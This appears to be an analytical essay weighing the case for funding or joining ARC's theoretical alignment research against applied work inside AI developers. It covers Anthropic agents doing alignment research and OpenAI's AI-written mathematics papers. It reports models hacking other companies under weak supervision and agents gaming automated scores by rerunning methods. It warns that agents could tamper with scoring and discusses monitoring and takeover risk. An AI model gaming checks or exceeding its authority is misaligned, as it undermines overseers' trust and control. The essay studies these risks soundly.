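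Habryka wasn't persuaded. He thought most of what people call alignment research is building reinforcement learning tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour, and he couldn't name a technique in use that had a chance of scaling. As far as he could tell, the recent cybersecurity incidents had happened at similar rates in every developer's models, although the developers had invested very different amounts in alignment. He also pointed out that companies were running frontier models with so little supervision that they took weeks to notice the models hacking into other companies.

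Christiano says developers can already adjust the training tasks, train on documents about the intended behaviour and have a model monitor traffic. He thinks these techniques are more likely to help than Habryka does, and they did not resolve the disagreement. Habryka's evidence about what developers do now and Christiano's claim about what they could do don't refute each other.

If Habryka is right, the chance that existing methods break down may be far above 30%, which would make a backup plan worth more. Doubling that chance might double ARC's 0.4 points if nothing else changed. But methods that weak would probably fail sooner, leaving ARC less time. A company that can't supervise its test environments also seems unlikely to run an experimental estimator alongside its most expensive training run.

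### Using workable methods badly

Christiano thinks it is fairly likely that existing methods could scale to superhuman AI but that an AI takeover happens anyway because developers don't apply them well enough. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC, and says a technical person should by default try to reduce that risk. Much of this work has to happen inside developers, because they control training runs and monitoring.

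The incidents of 2026 support this view. OpenAI's responders saw suspicious activity before the Hugging Face attack and advised that nobody needed to stop it. Better procedures might have changed their advice, but no theorem about neural networks would have.

Christiano doesn't say how much of the takeover risk comes from methods that break down and how much from methods that developers use badly. If each accounts for 10 of the 20 points, and the 500 people in iterative alignment together remove half of the risk from badly used methods, each team of five would remove 0.05 points. ARC's 0.4 points would be eight times as much. If ARC's chance of success were only 1%, it would remove 0.04 points, slightly less than a team of five in iterative alignment. The two would be equal at 1.25%.

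These inputs are invented, but they show that the choice depends heavily on whether ARC's chance is nearer 10% or 1%. They also describe an average team. A sixth person on a well-staffed evaluation project probably adds less than average, while someone who can fix a serious gap in a developer's monitoring may add far more.

Christiano answers that many people already do the applied work and very few do ARC's. He now thinks the large majority of alignment research should build a scientific understanding of how models behave, with a little effort going to fundamentally new methods. Because he is asking for a small share of the field's resources, someone can accept most of the case for working inside AI developers and still want ARC to exist.

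### Agents that do alignment research

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested how much alignment work AI agents can already do. They gave each team of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, one alignment failure to fix, such as sycophancy or vulnerability to jailbreaks. The agents read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's findings and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

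The researchers barred the agents from using test data or copying answers from stronger models. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on another test the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, since the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

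In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early, mostly unaligned version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it raised that version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

The ability checks would have missed a fall of up to about 11 points, and scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent more intent on reward might tamper with the scoring. They don't claim that the results extend to research that can't be scored automatically.

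Only some of the problems on ARC's agenda have an objective score. Estimating the accuracy of the 432-parameter network has one, because anyone can compare the estimate's error with the error from sampling. There is no such score for choosing a starting assumption about text or defining what a model should be aligned to.

Even the problems with a score may suit these agents less well than sycophancy did. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed followed one published approach. When the researchers removed the literature survey, the agents achieved 21% of the possible improvement, down from 29%. That comparison rests on single runs, but if it holds up, agents will be less useful to ARC, which works on problems with hardly any literature.

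The agents are cheap, though. Each costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours costs about $960. ARC spends about $400,000 a year on one researcher, which would cover the model fees for 11 agents running day and night for a year, but not the cost of processors.

### What has happened to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's recent mathematics is closer to what ARC's theorists do. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant enough. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time.

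OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*).

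About 42% of the main results come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Most of the doubt concerns the rest. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, and some to contain possibly serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell which kinds of problem the model is good at.

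Checking depends on very few people. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) cites Alexander Dunn, who said on 22 October that he believed one manuscript about the Riemann zeta function was correct, though he and others were still reviewing it. The proof used techniques that Dunn helped develop. If ARC's five researchers divided 722 manuscripts about neural networks among themselves and spent a week on each, they would need nearly three years to read them all.

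A Lean proof removes some of this work, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement. OpenAI's solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, came with a Lean proof in September. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, but in a different way from the paper.

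Computers can also shorten a proof after they have found it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Within a week his colleagues had cut the code from 17 million lines to 76,000, and two outside mathematicians had run successful checks on the proof. An account for human readers runs to 265 pages and is still incomplete. If this holds up, mathematicians can now be confident that a theorem is true long before they understand why.

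### Whether AI labour helps a small team

ARC wants to automate its own research as quickly as possible, so it advertised for an automation lead. Hiring has held ARC back more than money has, so AI agents could help it a great deal. Agents don't need to spend two years learning the subject or be persuaded to leave a university.

Access to the best models may be harder to get. *First Proof* tested AI on research mathematics by giving models ten small, unpublished theorems to prove. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models proved two of them. Outside groups that connected several models together proved one more, while Google and OpenAI at least partly solved eight. The companies may have used better models that they hadn't released. If gaps like this persist, AI will speed up theory work at the developers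 more than at ARC.

The same systems could also make ARC's present work redundant. If AI made theorists 20 times faster from 2028, all of ARC's work from 2027 would take about 18 days to do in 2028. Christiano replies that preparation will still matter, because people will be short of attention and slow to trust unfamiliar ideas. Saving 18 days could also matter a lot in an emergency. But the example suggests that ARC shouldn't spend 2027 on calculations that a later model could do overnight.

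Turning vague questions into ones a computer can score is the work most likely to keep its value, because agents make rapid progress once they have a score. ARC did this when it adopted the matching sampling principle and released AlgZoo, but it hasn't done so for real data or anomaly detection.

Lean can solve only part of the problem of trusting the results. Suppose an AI system proved that some estimator is accurate for a class of trained networks. Lean could confirm the proof, however long, so nobody would have to trust the system that wrote it. But ARC's researchers would still need to read the theorem's statement, which might be only a page, and make sure that the class included the network they cared about.

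A program can't yet check ARC's explanations, because they rest on heuristic arguments and nobody has formally defined what makes a heuristic argument valid. If an agent claimed that its explanation captured all the structure in a frontier model, ARC would have to test that claim by experiment, and experiments help least with events too rare to sample. Agents may therefore finish the theorems well before anyone can trust the explanations.

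Experts are also still sorting out how much of the mathematics is new. In August, OpenAI released ten results that it described as resolving or substantially advancing long-standing problems (OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). According to experts cited by Scientific American, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Poor citation is a fault in a mathematics paper, but it would hardly matter to ARC, which needs a method that works, whoever thought of it first.

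### Different answers for a funder, a mathematician and a developer

A funder can compare the cost of reducing the risk by one percentage point. At $2 million a year, ARC's five researchers would cost $6 million over three years. If their work reduces the risk by 0.4 percentage points, each point costs $15 million. If the chance of success is 1%, each point costs $150 million. Redwood Research's $36 million from Coefficient Giving would have to reduce the risk by 2.4 points to match ARC at $15 million per point, but by only 0.24 points to match it at $150 million.

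These are averages for the whole team. ARC can't hire quickly, so an extra million would buy less than the first one did. A funder who puts the chance at a few per cent or more should keep funding the existing team, pay someone else to test its methods, and spend most of the remaining money on applied work. At 1% or below, ARC has no clear advantage, and a funder would need some other reason to choose it, such as the techniques that Matolcsi thought the research might produce. The funder shouldn't add a bonus for diversification, because the 0.4 points already include the value of having a method that works when the others fail.

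A mathematician choosing a job should care more about who would otherwise take it than about ARC's average impact. Someone who can already prove theorems about random functions and would otherwise stay in pure mathematics gives up little alignment work by joining ARC. Someone equally good at running experiments on large models gives up more, and Christiano's default advice to that person would probably be to join a developer or an evaluation group.

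A doctoral student who needs three years of training before contributing may be ready only after AI can do the work, so a ten-week visit is a safer start than a new degree. If ARC's bet fails, ARC may well know within a year, so a mathematician who joins now need not spend a career on a mistake. Using some of that year to learn to direct AI agents and check their proofs would help, since those skills will be useful wherever the mathematician works next.

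A developer faces a much smaller decision, because it has no finished method to adopt. It should first make proper use of the methods it has, since failures of supervision have already let its models attack other companies. But it could also help ARC by including some of ARC's open problems in its evaluations. OpenAI gave its unreleased model 4,000 mathematical problems in one evaluation. Adding 40 of ARC's, each scored automatically, would make such a run only 1% larger and let ARC's theorists use a model they can't otherwise access. Because Christiano has a conflict of interest, someone else at the company should make that decision, and the company should offer the same to other theory teams.
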